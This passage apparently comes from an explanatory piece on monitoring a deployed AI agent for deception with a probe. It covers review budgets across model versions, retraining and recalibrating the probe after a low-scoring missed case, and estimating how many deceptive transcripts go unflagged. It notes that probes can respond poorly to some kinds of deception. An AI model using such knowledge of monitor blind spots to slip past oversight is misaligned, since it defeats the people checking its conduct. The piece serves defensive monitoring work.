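One confirmed positive makes others more likely in the same model version, so the company should move reviews to that version. Suppose one version handles 100,000 of the million daily transcripts and produces all ten positives. Half the budget would cover its 500 highest-scoring transcripts, which would include 75% of the positives. The whole budget would raise that to 85%, but nobody would read the other versions' transcripts, and the company can't be sure that those contain no positives.

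A low score on a real positive means that the probe responds poorly to that kind of deception, and retraining the probe is a better remedy than lowering the threshold for all traffic to catch the new case. If a customer's complaint revealed a positive that had scored 2.5, for example, lowering the threshold to 2.5 would flag about 21,000 transcripts a day.

A small amount of data from actual use can improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues improved theirs by training it further on 32 labelled examples from the setting in which they tested it, half of them positive. Starting from a probe trained on synthetic data worked better than using the new examples alone. The company could produce more examples by rerunning the agent from the same starting point, although these would be variations on one case, not independent positives. A retrained probe gives different scores, so the company has to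 recalibrate on new benign traffic before using it. The company should also rescore old transcripts, since similar cases may have gone unnoticed.

How the company found the case also affects its estimate of how many others there are. A positive from the top of the queue counts as roughly one case, but a positive found among 6,000 randomly chosen transcripts implies a rate of about 167 per million, with a 95% interval from 4 to 930. That would suggest the monitor is missing far more positives than the ten per million the company had assumed in total, and would justify moving more of the budget to random review until the estimate is more precise.
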